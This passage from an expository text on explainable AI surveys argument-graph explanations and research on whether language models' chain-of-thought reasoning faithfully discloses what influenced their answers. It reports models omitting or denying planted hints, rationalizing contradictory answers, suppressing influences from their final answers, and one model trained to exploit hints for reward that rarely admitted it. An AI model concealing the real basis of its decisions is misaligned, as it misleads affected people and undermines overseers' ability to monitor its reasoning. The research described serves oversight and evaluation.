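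The same graph can also be used to answer questions of the form "Why this and not that?" Borg and Bex take the arguments that defend the accepted conclusion and keep those that also defeat the rejected one. In the extension that includes fraud, the argument that the complaint can't be retracted defends the verdict of fraud and defeats the objection that there was no reason to investigate.

### Support links and numerical strengths

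Many practical decisions involve reasons of different weight on both sides. Later frameworks therefore add support links between arguments and give each argument a **base score** between 0 and 1, which is its strength before accounting for other arguments. A formula then calculates each argument's final strength from its base score and the final strengths of its supporters and attackers.

A common formula is DF-QuAD, short for "discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate". It first combines all the attackers of an argument into one number, and all the supporters into another:

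combined strength = 1 − (1 − v₁)(1 − v₂) … (1 − vₙ)

Two attackers of 0.6 and 0.5 combine to 0.8, so several objections add up without ever exceeding 1. If there are none, the combined strength is 0. Call the base score b, the combined support s and the combined attack a. Then:

- if s is at least a, final strength = b + (1 − b)(s − a)
- if a is greater than s, final strength = b − b(a − s)

Suppose the claim that the bank should approve a loan starts at a neutral score of 0.5. The applicant's savings support the claim with a strength of 0.8, and the repayments, at 38% of income, attack it with a strength of 0.6. The claim's final score is 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.6) = 0.6. If the bank approves anything above 0.5, the applicant gets the loan.

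If the attacker's strength rises to 0.9, the claim falls to 0.5 − 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.8) = 0.45, which is a refusal. If the attacker instead stays at 0.6 but is itself attacked by a new argument of strength 0.5, that the largest of the debts ends in two months, its strength drops to 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. The claim then rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.3) = 0.75. A reader can check these steps by hand, and one who disputes a number can work out the result with a different one.

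### When the graph decides, and when it describes something else

How much such a graph guarantees depends on how it relates to the system that made the decision. *Argumentative XAI* (Čyras, Rago and colleagues, 2021), a survey of explanations built from argument graphs, distinguishes three cases.

An **intrinsic** explanation comes from a system that computes its decisions from arguments. For example, one film recommender did not suggest *Hulk* to a user called Ana because an argument against the film defeated the argument for it. The graph of arguments produced the decision, so execution is assured. Dependence is easy to test by deleting an argument and recalculating. Completeness holds for the calculation, but not for whatever supplied the arguments. The semantics guarantees neither meaning nor correctness, since the formula gives the same result whether a sentence about savings is true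 or false.

A **complete** explanation uses arguments to represent exactly a system that works in some other way. In one of the survey's examples, a program assigns jobs to machines. The explainer represents each possible assignment as an argument and each scheduling constraint as an attack. An inefficient schedule then corresponds to a set of arguments containing a conflict, which identifies two jobs to swap. The scheduler doesn't compute with arguments, so the graph is not a literal record of its execution. But the match is exact, so conclusions about dependence and completeness carry over to the scheduler. The main weakness is that the argument terms may not have their usual meaning. Another example turns PageRank, Google's original method of ranking webpages, into a graph in which links support and attack pages, but "attack" there means only a negative effect on a score, not an objection.

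Even an exact explanation may omit the criterion used to make the decision. Fan and Toni (2022), in *Explainable Decision Making with Lean and Argumentative Explanations*, imagine a financial adviser who recommends bonds because they meet the client's goals of stability and low risk. They call this a lean explanation. It justifies the choice but doesn't show whether the adviser wants every goal met or cares only about the most important one. Their argumentative explanation is a dispute in which an opponent questions whether bonds meet each goal and a proponent has to prove that they do. The structure of the dispute reflects the criterion, and Fan and Toni show how to extract the lean explanation from it.

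An **approximate** explanation matches the original system only in part. For example, some researchers extract rules from a neural network and explain its output with a graph of arguments built from those rules. The graph guarantees none of the first three claims about the network. It may still be a good guide, but a reader needs experiments to know that, as with any self-explanation.

### Language models that write the arguments

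Someone has to supply the arguments, and for most everyday questions no database of them exists. Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, have a language model do it. Their system, ArgLLM, judges whether a claim is true in three steps:

1. The model writes one argument for the claim and one against it, or declines if it has no convincing argument. It can then do the same for each of those arguments, which gives a graph of seven including the claim.
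2. In separate prompts, the model gives each argument a score between 0% and 100%.
3. DF-QuAD calculates the strength of the claim. Above 0.5, the verdict is "true".

They tested this on three sets of 500 claims, half of them true. One set covers popular misconceptions, one needs several steps of reasoning, and one comes from medical licensing questions. Seven models judged all three sets, and an eighth, GPT-4o, judged only the medical one. Averaging their results over the 22 combinations of model and dataset gives these figures, where guessing would score 50% and the graphs have one argument on each side:

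| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought, then an answer | 69% |
| Direct question | 67% |
| Argument graph, with the claim starting at the model's own confidence in it | 67% |
| The model's stated confidence, with no arguments | 66% |
| Argument graph, with the claim starting at 0.5 | 61% |

Freedman and colleagues conclude that ArgLLM is explainable and performs comparably with chain of thought. That is fair for the version that starts from the model's confidence, but its accuracy seems to come mostly from that confidence. When the verdict depended only on the arguments, accuracy fell by about six points. When the confidence was put back, accuracy was almost the same as using the confidence without any arguments. GPT-4o showed a similar pattern on the medical claims, scoring 85% when asked directly, 83% with a graph that started from its confidence and 74% with one that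 started at 0.5.

Their own illustration shows that the arguments may contribute little to the final score. The claim that Spain once banned Kepler's works has a supporting argument scored 0.85 and an attacking argument scored 0.70, and its final score is 0.75. DF-QuAD would give only 0.575 from a neutral starting score of 0.5, so the claim must have started at about 0.71. The two arguments raised the score by only about 0.04, and the graph contains no reason for the starting score.

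The models in that experiment are old, but the pattern persists with newer ones. *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (Han, Xiong and Ma, 2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 2,186 questions about real debates, such as which side won or whether Wikipedia's editors deleted an article. Asked directly, the model was right 74.4% of the time. ArgLLM with a neutral start was right 65.7% of the time, and a second layer of arguments lowered that to 64.6%.

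Han and colleagues then designed a version for debates, in which the model argues from the viewpoint of each speaker in the debate. The claim's starting strength comes from a separate "decision model", which returns a probability for each of a fixed set of answers. This version reached 78.4%, compared with 77.0% for the decision model alone. The graph helped most where the decision model was unsure. Where the decision model's confidence was 80% or more, the graph corrected 25 errors and introduced 33 new ones.

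The DF-QuAD formula itself seemed to improve accuracy. When Han and colleagues instead asked a language model to judge from the same graph, scores and starting probability, accuracy was 75.1%, lower than with the formula.

### What stays opaque

Freedman and colleagues call ArgLLM's graphs faithful explanations, in the way that a decision tree's rules explain its output. This is true of the third step, because the verdict provably follows from the arguments and their scores. The first two steps, writing the arguments and scoring them, are ordinary language-model output, and the graph doesn't record why the model wrote these arguments or chose these scores.

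Suppose the model scores the repayment argument at 0.6 for an applicant in one postcode and at 0.9 for an applicant with identical finances two miles away. By the calculation above, the first applicant's claim ends at 0.6 and the second's at 0.45, so the bank approves the first and refuses the second. Each graph records its own calculation fully and accurately, but neither includes the postcode. The programs that language models write also don't show what influenced the numbers in them, but a reader could at least check a 35% limit against the bank's lending manual, whereas no manual lists the right strength for an argument about repayments.

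The scores are also hard to interpret. ArgLLM prompts the model to rate how likely an argument is to be valid, considering both whether it is true and how well it supports or refutes the statement. A true but barely relevant argument and a relevant but doubtful one could both receive 0.5. MYCIN's certainty factors had a similar defect. Han and colleagues score truth and relevance separately, and merging the two scores lowered accuracy by 1.7 points.

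The verdict can also depend on how the third step treats a strength of exactly 0.5. Freedman and colleagues require a strength above 0.5 for "true", but *MArgE* (2025), a paper on merging arguments from several language models, describes ArgLLM as counting exactly 0.5 as true as well. A claim that starts neutral and whose supporter and attacker have equal scores ends at exactly 0.5, so the two versions of the rule give it different verdicts.

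In some successors, the decision computed from the graph can be overridden. *ARGORA* (2026) treats its graphs as causal models, so it can calculate what would happen if an argument were different. It also has a language model judge the discussion without seeing the graph or its scores, and Han and colleagues say the system includes overrides aligned with that judge. The guarantee does not apply to any decision that an override settles.

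Han and colleagues' own method for fact-checking also leaves the final answer to a language model. Each retrieved passage counts as an argument, and when two passages conflict, the more credible one attacks the other. In one example, the question was whether a very spicy pepper burned a hole in a man's oesophagus. A headline described a burn, but the article beneath it attributed the tear to vomiting. The article defeated the headline because it had a higher credibility score (0.62 against 0.40). The language model answered "yes" when given only the passages, but correctly answered "no" when it also received the credibility scores and the list of accepted passages.

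It did not have to use that list, though. The list also usually added little information, because the calculation accepted all ten passages for 73% of the questions in one dataset, 82% in another and 94% in the third.

### Contesting a decision by changing one argument

The strongest practical case for these graphs is that people can correct them. A user who objects to a chatbot's answer may get a better one, a worse one or an apology followed by the same one. With DF-QuAD, Freedman and colleagues prove that a change never pushes the verdict the wrong way. Strengthening or adding an argument on the claim's side cannot lower the claim, and strengthening or adding one on the other side cannot raise it. (An objection to an objection is on the claim's side.)

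*ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) presents a web application where users can correct a model's decision by changing the scores of arguments or adding their own. In one example, the model wrongly judged a claim to be false because of an attacking argument with a score of 0.9. A user who spots the fallacy in that argument can lower its score to 0.5, which changes the verdict to "true".

The proof doesn't guarantee that a correction will have any effect. If one attacker has strength 1, the combined attack is already 1, and weakening any other attacker changes nothing. The quadratic energy formula satisfies a stricter version of the property, in which such changes do move the result.

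Corrections in ArgLLM also apply to only one case, because the next applicant gets a new graph with new scores. In *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs*, Dejl, Williams and Toni (2026) address this with ArgEval, a system that builds one general graph in advance for each possible decision. They tested it on treatments for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, using arguments from four clinical guidelines. Each argument has a condition. One objection, for example, applies only if the tumour involves a critical area of the brain or the patient scores below 50 on a standard scale of fitness. For each patient, the language model only extracts the facts. Ordinary software then removes the arguments whose conditions aren't met and does the remaining calculations.

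A bank that worked this way would fix every score before it saw an applicant. The applicant's postcode could then affect the result only through a condition that mentions it, which anyone could find, or through a mistake in extracting the facts. This prevents most of the hidden influence that ArgLLM allows.

On 360 invented patients and nine treatments, the best version of ArgEval matched 88.2% of the labels, which came from rules that an oncologist had reviewed. The same language model, asked directly, matched 86.3%. Other versions of ArgEval did far worse, with the lowest matching 44%. The measure was also lenient, because the score ranges for "recommended", "maybe recommended" and "not recommended" overlap or meet at 0.5. A treatment that starts at 0.5 and has no applicable arguments may therefore count as right whatever its label. But the best version also ranked treatments better than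 the model did when asked directly, so leniency can't explain the whole result.

ArgEval performed worse when the model set each treatment's starting score than when every treatment started at 0.5, although model-set starting scores had improved ArgLLM's verdicts. Dejl and colleagues suggest that a treatment with a high general score may still be wrong for a particular patient. The difference also fits the reading that ArgLLM's starting score carries the model's own answer to the question. ArgEval's model set its scores before seeing a patient, so it had no answer to include in them.

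To test whether the system's decisions could be contested, Dejl and colleagues took a mediocre version of it and corrected its output for one patient. It had ranked an intensive course of radiotherapy and surgery above temozolomide, a suitable chemotherapy drug. They slightly adjusted the scores of the arguments about radiotherapy. They also clarified two definitions so that the model would recognise that a tumour in the thalamus, deep in the brain, rules out surgery. The match rate over all patients rose from 80.1% to 87.8%, a gain of about 250 of the 3,240 labels.

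Correcting one case therefore improved others. But a third of the invented patients had a tumour in the thalamus, so a single clarification affected many cases, and real patients would vary more. The people making the corrections also knew the right answers. Dejl and colleagues did not test whether a doctor in a clinic would find the faulty argument, and they leave user studies to future work.

### A list of pros and cons on request

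Now suppose the bank has no graph. Its model refuses the loan, and someone then asks the model for reasons for and against. It might write the same sentences ArgLLM would have written. But no calculation connects them to the refusal, so crossing out the sentence about repayments would not change the decision.

Formal conditions could weed out some bad lists. Kotonya and Toni (2024), in *Towards a Framework for Evaluating Explanations in Automated Fact Verification*, propose several for explanations that consist of arguments with links of attack and support:

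- **Non-circularity.** No chain of attacks or supports leads from an argument back to itself.
- **Dialectical faithfulness.** The balance of arguments matches the model's confidence. For a prediction with top confidence, no argument contradicts the conclusion. With high confidence, the arguments for the prediction are stronger than their attackers. With low confidence, they are weak or face a stronger opponent.
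- **Acceptability.** This applies when arguments simply win or lose. The arguments for a confident prediction can defend themselves against every attack, and those for an unsure prediction can't.

The first condition is stricter than it looks. One of the paper's examples is the claim that the King of the United States lives in the White House. Two arguments against it are that the country has no king and that the White House is the president's residence. In one version of the explanation, these arguments support each other, which forms a circle. Two arguments with opposite conclusions typically attack each other, which also forms a circle.

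Dialectical faithfulness is a weaker property than faithfulness as Jacovi and Goldberg define it, because it compares the explanation with the model's confidence and not with how the model reached its decision. If the applicant's postcode made the model certain that it should refuse, an explanation containing only a single unopposed argument about repayments would still be dialectically faithful. Adding the applicant's nine years with the same employer as an argument for approval would make the explanation fail this test, even though the argument is true and relevant. Kotonya and Toni offer formulas for measuring some of these conditions but report no experiments with them.

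### Arguments as justification

Someone could accept all this and still defend such lists, on the grounds that arguments are meant to justify a decision and give people something to challenge, and don't need to describe what happened inside the model. Herrewijnen and colleagues come close to this view when they propose treating self-explanations as arguments to weigh.

The defence can be tested with an applicant who proves that the bank's figures are wrong and that repayments take only 28% of income. If the explanation was a list written on request, this correction removes its strongest reason, but the refusal may stand because the model based it on the postcode. A loan officer might read the list and reconsider, but then it is the officer who makes the decision depend on the arguments.

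With an ArgLLM graph, the same correction lowers the repayment argument's score or removes the argument, and the strength of the claim rises. This supports the defence fairly well, because the applicant can argue that 0.9 is too harsh and have it reduced to 0.6 without learning that the postcode caused it. Repairing the decision therefore didn't require a description of the model's inner workings. The problem is hard to notice, though, because 0.9 looks no stranger than 0.6 until someone compares the graph with a neighbour's. ArgEval's shared scores would make that comparison unnecessary.

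People can therefore use arguments to contest a decision even if the arguments don't describe the language model, provided that the decision depends on them. This dependence is one of the claims the defence was meant to avoid, and a list of arguments written after the decision doesn't satisfy it.

People can also contest a score when they are mistaken. If an applicant persuades the bank to cut the score of a sound objection from 0.6 to 0.1, the claim's score rises from 0.6 to 0.85, just as it would if the correction were justified. Somebody has to rule on each challenge, because the graph and its semantics cannot establish whether a new score is better than the old one. The law in some places gives people a right to make such challenges, and experiments have examined how well readers judge when they see arguments for both sides.

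## Experiments that change the input and check the stated reasons

Changing the applicant's postcode showed that both explanations of the loan refusal were incomplete. Researchers use the same method to test whether language models' explanations are complete. They change one thing in the input, see whether the answer changes, and check whether the explanation mentions what they changed.

### Planting a hint

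Many studies use multiple-choice questions instead of loans and add a hint that favours one of the options. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, followed these steps:

1. The model answers a question without any hint.
2. The experimenter picks a wrong option at random and adds a hint in its favour, for example that a Stanford professor believes it is the answer.
3. The model answers again. The experimenter keeps only the questions where it switched to the hinted option.
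4. A judge, usually another language model, reads the reasoning for those questions and decides whether it acknowledges the hint.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and switches to the hinted option on 40 of them. Its reasoning mentions the hint in 10 of those 40 cases, so its disclosure rate is 25%. The other 60 questions don't count because the hint did not change the answer.

Some of the 40 might have switched anyway. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that the same model can answer the same question differently from one run to the next, and they warn against treating a single run as conclusive. One way to correct for this is to look at switches that the hint can't easily explain. Say each question has four options, and 6 answers moved to one of the two options that were neither the original answer nor the hinted one. That is about 3 per option, so about 3 of the 40 switches to the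 hinted option were probably chance too. The hint then accounts for 37 switches, and the corrected rate is 10/37, or 27%. In general:

corrected rate = m / (s − r/(k − 2))

Here m is the number of switched answers that mention the hint, s the number of switches to the hinted option, r the number of switches elsewhere and k the number of options. The formula assumes that chance switches are spread evenly and that none of them mention the hint. The correction has a large effect only when the hint is weak. If only 5 answers had switched to the hinted option, about 2 of them would be due to the hint, which is too few to support a percentage.

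### From 2023 to the reasoning models

The hint tests go back to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* by Turpin and colleagues (2023). They built biases into prompts for BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult tasks for language models. As Young describes it, they arranged the answers in the worked examples in a positional pattern, or attributed an answer to an authority. The biases systematically shifted the models' answers, but the models' step-by-step explanations didn't mention them.

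Developers then began to train "reasoning models", which write a long chain of thought before they answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested two of these in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), using six types of hint. When a hint changed the model's answer, the chain of thought mentioned the hint 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% of the time for DeepSeek-R1. Chains of thought that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so lack of space does not obviously explain the omissions. Rewarding the models for correct answers increased disclosure a little at first, but the improvement then levelled off. When the training instead taught a model to exploit hints for reward, its chain of thought mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

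*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes cases in which reasoning models demonstrably used a hint in a question but wrote that they saw none, which is worse than not mentioning it.

Young extended the test to 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 questions on academic subjects. Hints added as text changed 10,276 answers. Claude Sonnet 4, used as the judge, classified the reasoning as acknowledging the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained almost none of the difference.

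DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice its rate in the Anthropic study. Young suggests three reasons: his hints were more explicit, the company serving the model may have updated it, and his judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgments. Disclosure also varies with the type of hint within a single study. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025), R1 disclosed a professor's opinion 59% of the time but black squares marking an option only 25% of the time. A disclosure rate therefore depends on both the model and the hints, so neither 25% nor 75% should be quoted as a model's general honesty.

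### What counts as disclosure

Young also scored the same answers with a second method. It first searched the reasoning for telltale phrases, such as "the professor believes", and counted any match as disclosure. Only if it found none did it ask three language models whether the reasoning depended on the hint. Claude Sonnet 4 answered that stricter question for every case. The two methods gave these disclosure rates:

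| Hint in favour of the option | Answers changed | Claude Sonnet 4 | Phrase search, then three judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose it in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes it | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Tags attached to the question give it as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects it | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone found it through unauthorised access to the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

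The professor hint ranks first by one method and second to last by the other. Almost every chain of thought mentioned the professor, but Claude Sonnet 4 judged that only about half of them relied on the professor's view. A model can write that the professor's opinion shouldn't settle the matter, find another argument for the same option and choose it. In that case, the hint changed the answer and the reasoning mentions it, but a reader would conclude that it had no effect.

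*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026), a study of 15 models, therefore counted a mention as disclosure only if the reasoning stated an intention to tailor the answer to the user's preference. It also checked whether the models wrote about being tested. They rarely did, but the rate reached 14% for Kimi K2.6 with one kind of cue. A model that suspects it is being tested might treat a planted hint differently from a real influence in a loan application.

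Whether a person learns about the hint also depends on which text they read. In Young's study, a keyword search found the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its chains of thought and none of its final answers. Young thinks the models recognise the influence and suppress it, but a keyword search can't show this, and a final answer may leave out most of the reasoning simply because it is short. In either case, an applicant who sees only the final answer is less likely to learn what influenced the decision.

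### Is an omission unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to calling these explanations unfaithful. They argue that any short text about a large computation has to leave things out, so an explanation that omits a hint may only be incomplete, and the reasoning it contains could still have contributed to the answer. They support this partly with experiments in which they remove or alter the reasoning and check whether the answer changes.

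They also sampled many explanations for each question. If a model omits the hint only because it is summarising, some of its explanations should mention the hint by chance. For the small model Gemma 3 4B and the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 explanations mentioned the hint was close to 90%. For two other small models, it stayed below 50%. When the hint was in tags or marked by black squares, extra samples made little difference for any of the three models.

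The 90% figure is possible even if most individual explanations omit the hint. If each explanation had only a 13% chance of mentioning it, 16 attempts would produce at least one mention 89% of the time. The loan applicant gets only one explanation, and it may not be one that mentions the postcode. Zaman and Srivastava are right that an omission doesn't prove that the stated steps are false. But an explanation that omits the postcode is still incomplete, and this applicant needs a complete one.

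### Contradictory answers to natural questions

A planted hint is artificial, and a model might treat ordinary questions differently. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for a similar failure without planting hints. They wrote 4,834 pairs of questions that differ only in the order of the two things compared, such as "Is X south of Y?" and "Is Y south of X?" In each pair, the correct answer to one question is yes and to the other is no.

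In one pair of questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash compared the Ajay River in India with the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Asked whether the river is further south, it answered no, and its stated reason was correct: India is in the northern hemisphere. Asked whether the salt flat is further south, it answered no again, and its stated reason was that the comparison makes no sense across continents. Over 200 runs of each question, it answered no to the first 99% of the time and to the second 63% of the time. In other pairs, models changed a fact between questions, such as a film's release date, which allowed the same answer to both.

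To avoid counting random errors, the researchers ran each question ten times and set three conditions for a contradiction:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- Across all questions of the same type, the model's answers leaned at least 5 percentage points towards yes or no.
- The question it did worse on was the one where the correct answer went against that leaning.

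By these criteria, GPT-4o-mini contradicted itself on 13.49% of pairs, Claude 3.5 Haiku on 7.42% and DeepSeek-R1 on 0.37%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a small reasoning budget, did so on two pairs (0.04%). With a much larger budget, its rate rose slightly because it made up reasons for answers it had previously declined to give. The researchers collected more responses from the eight models with the lowest rates, and on average 76% of the contradictory pairs still met the criteria.

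The 0.04% rate and the same model's 25% disclosure rate have different denominators, so comparing them does not show that hints exaggerate the problem. The hint test counts only answers that the hint changed, whereas this test counts every pair, including the great majority where the model had no difficulty. A low rate here mostly means that a bias towards yes or no seldom affected the model's answers. It is weak evidence of what the model's explanation would mention when the bias did affect an answer.

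The cause is also less certain than with a planted hint, where the experimenter knows what changed the answer. Changing the order of a question could change which facts the model recalls, and those facts could then be the real reason for a different answer. Arcuschin and colleagues think rationalization is more likely, partly because they found signs of the leaning in the models' internal states before the reasoning began. They call this evidence preliminary.

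### Tests of newer models

The hint test has another weakness, which *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* calls the "vanishing signal problem". The test works only when hints change a model's answers, so there is less to measure as models become harder to mislead. The paper quotes Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the company stated that it had no "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness".

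Hints still change some models' answers. Averaged over the types of hint, Young's models switched to the hinted option on 20% to 45% of questions, although his hints were unusually blunt. Developers have also resumed reporting on whether chains of thought are faithful. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both publish evaluations but use different methods. Google DeepMind has studied the subject in separate papers but doesn't report evaluations systematically in its safety framework reports. Readers therefore can't use developers' documents to rank the newest models on disclosure.

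### Comparing mentions with effects

A disclosure rate also doesn't penalize a model for mentioning too much, so a model that mentioned every hint, including hints that didn't affect its answer, would score perfectly. To fix this, Siegel and colleagues designed a 2024 test that inserts random adjectives and adverbs into questions and measures whether explanations mention influential words more often than words that made no difference.

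To measure a word's effect, they compare the probability the model gives to each possible answer before (P) and after (Q) the insertion:

impact = ½ × the sum of |P − Q| over all the answers

In one example, the model has to decide whether a text about a carriage pulled by four horses implies that the horses are scrawny. Inserting "joyous" before "horses" had an impact of 0.7. The model's new explanation mentioned the inserted word, stating that the horses are not scrawny because they are joyous.

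Using probabilities also avoids an arbitrary cut-off. If one word raises the probability of an answer from 49% to 51%, the model's choice changes, but the impact is only 0.02. Another word might raise it from 1% to 49%, an impact of 0.48, without changing the choice. Under a test that looks only at the final choice, the explanation should mention the first word and not the second. Some of the hints that explanations omit in hint tests may be like the first word, with a slight effect that changed the answer only because the model was nearly undecided.

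The score is the correlation between impact and mention, where a mention counts as 1 and an omission as 0. In a made-up example, four insertions have impacts of 0.7, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1. If the explanations mention the first two, the correlation is 0.96. If they mention the first and third instead, it is 0.19. If they mention all four, mentions don't vary, so the correlation is undefined and the explanations earn no credit.

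This changed the ranking of tasks. When a word had changed the answer to a common-sense multiple-choice question, explanations from the largest Llama 2 model left it out only 24% of the time, the model's best result on any task. But whether an explanation mentioned a word was almost uncorrelated with the word's effect on the answer, because the explanations repeated so much of the question that they mentioned irrelevant words nearly as often.

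Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations for Commonsense Tasks*, repeated the test on 62 models, using a simpler score that needs only the final answers. Larger models scored higher within each family. The researchers also asked models for explanations ranging from "very concise" to "very comprehensive". Longer explanations mentioned more of the words that had affected the answer, but also more that hadn't. Models trained to follow instructions mostly made a different trade-off between omitting words that mattered and including words that didn't, compared with models that imitated human explanations, and weren't clearly better overall. A higher disclosure rate for a new model may therefore only mean that it writes longer explanations.

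These scores rely on a search for the inserted word, which misses synonyms and counts sentences that dismiss the word as irrelevant. The tests also change one word at a time, so they can miss a reason when another reason is enough to produce the same decision. Suppose the loan model would refuse an applicant for either high repayments or a bad postcode. If the applicant has both, changing only the postcode does not change the refusal, and the test records that the postcode had no effect.

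The 2025 paper itself raises a deeper difficulty. If a problem has one natural solution, a competent model will use the same factors that a person would. It could then score well by giving reasons a person would find plausible, without any insight into how it reached its answer.

### Another run of the same model

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that models have no insight into how they produce their outputs. When a user asks a model to explain an output, the model predicts the explanation one token at a time, just as it did the output. An explanation of the mechanism would have to draw on the training data, the model's parameters or the activations that produced the output. If the model has no access to these when it writes the explanation, the explanation can't reflect them, except by coincidence. Asking for the answer and the explanation in one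 prompt doesn't help, because the explanation still isn't grounded in the process that produced the answer.

Sarkar calls such texts "exoplanations", because they stand outside the thing they explain. He gives the example of two New York lawyers who filed a brief containing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it replied that it was. Sarkar doesn't want systems to stop producing such text, which can help people think critically. He suggests that a chatbot asked to explain itself should say that it can't, then offer arguments for and against its original response.

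The weak point is the "if". The model recreates those activations as it writes, but experiments are needed to determine whether it uses them.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* tested this by measuring the simulatability of self-explanations. The researchers took records from seven datasets, on topics including heart disease, diabetes, staff leaving their jobs and moral dilemmas about self-driving cars. A model gave a yes-or-no style answer about one record and explained it. Five other models then predicted its answer for another record that differed in at most two respects, first without the explanation and then with it. The differences came from real records, unlike the random adjectives in the earlier tests. The study used 7,000 such pairs and 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3.

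The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations deliver:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the explanations have removed 9 of the 30 percentage points of error, a gain of 30%. All 18 models had gains, ranging from 11% to 37%, or between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points of accuracy. The average gain by dataset ranged from 6% on the moral dilemmas to 43% on diabetes. No explanation could have brought the gain to 100%, because the models' own answers varied between runs. For Qwen3-32B, the highest possible gain was about 78%, and the measured gain was 36%.

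Any sensible explanation might help an observer, whoever wrote it. The researchers therefore replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. Gains fell in every family of models, but not by much:

| Family | Model's own explanation | Another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
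| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The paper takes the difference as evidence that models have privileged knowledge of themselves. The result counts against the strongest form of Sarkar's claim, since an explanation with no relation to the model's behaviour would not beat one written by a stronger outside model. But explanations from a model given only the question and the answer produced around nine tenths of the gain. The remaining tenth needn't come from introspection, because a second run of the same model shares the tendencies of the first and may favour the same considerations without using any record of what happened. Sarkar could accept that and still maintain that the model isn't describing its own mechanism.

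Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were "highly misleading", meaning that all five observers predicted wrongly after reading them. The rate was 15.1% for the smallest Qwen model and 7.7% for GPT-5.2. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car drive on and kill four men when swerving would have killed four women. It explained that with equal numbers it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve and kill the men.

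Most of the misleading cases did not look like concealed prejudice. When models predicted people's incomes, changes in education or occupation made a misleading explanation more likely, while changes in sex, race or age made little difference. The researchers think models have trouble describing how they use the factors most relevant to a task. But they tested only situations in which the models had no clear incentive to misreport. Their score is also an average, so it gives little assurance about the worst cases.

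Using real records widens the search, but the search still can't include a factor that no column records. If the bank's table has no column for how formally an applicant writes, no two records in it can differ only in formality, so the test won't reveal a model that penalises informal letters. Hint tests have the same limit, because someone must think of the hint first. The bank would discover the postcode's effect only if someone thought to change the postcode.

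## Experiments that change the written reasoning and watch the answer

Changing the postcode shows that it affects the decision, but not how. The postcode might change the reasoning the model writes, which then leads to a refusal, or it might affect the answer directly, whatever the reasoning contains. To tell these apart, researchers edit the written reasoning and check whether the answer changes.

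### Direct and indirect effects

Suppose the model approves an application with a probability of 0.80, and changing the postcode lowers this to 0.50. The model also writes new reasoning for the new postcode, so the drop could come from the postcode directly or through the reasoning. To separate the two effects, the bank runs a third version with the new postcode but the old reasoning pasted in. If the probability falls only to 0.62, the postcode directly accounts for 18 of the 30 points, and the other 12 points, or 40% of the effect, came through the rewritten reasoning.

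Statisticians call this mediation analysis, and *Making Reasoning Matter* (2024) applied it to chains of thought. Zaman and Srivastava measure each route with its own swap. Let p(x, c) be the probability of an answer given the input x and the reasoning c, and let x′ and c′ be the changed versions:

direct effect = p(x′, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, c′) − p(x, c)

Measuring the indirect effect for the loan requires a fourth run, with the old postcode and the new reasoning. If that run gave 0.72, the indirect effect would be 8 points, and the direct and indirect effects would add up to 26 points instead of 30. The other 4 points appear only when the postcode and the reasoning change together. The share of the effect that passed through the text would be 40% if those 4 points were included and 27% if they were not.

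Zaman and Srivastava applied these formulas to planted hints that the reasoning never mentioned. With the professor hint, the indirect effect differed reliably from zero for all three of their small models on all three datasets. The direct effect was usually larger when tags in the question gave the answer away, and the indirect effect was usually larger when black squares marked the answer. The reasoning model Qwen3-32B gave odder results, since the reasoning it wrote after seeing the tags made the hinted answer *less* likely. But in most of these tests, reasoning that omitted the hint still carried part of the hint's effect.

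### Cutting, corrupting and rewording the text

The basic tests come from Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They took a language model with 175 billion parameters, had it reason through multiple-choice questions from eight datasets, and interfered with the reasoning in four ways:

- **Truncation.** They cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked for an answer straight away.
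- **Added mistakes.** They replaced one sentence with a wrong version, let the model continue from there and asked for an answer.
- **Paraphrase.** They had a model reword the reasoning, in case the exact phrasing carried hidden information.
- **Filler.** They replaced the reasoning with rows of dots, in case the model only needed extra rounds of computation.

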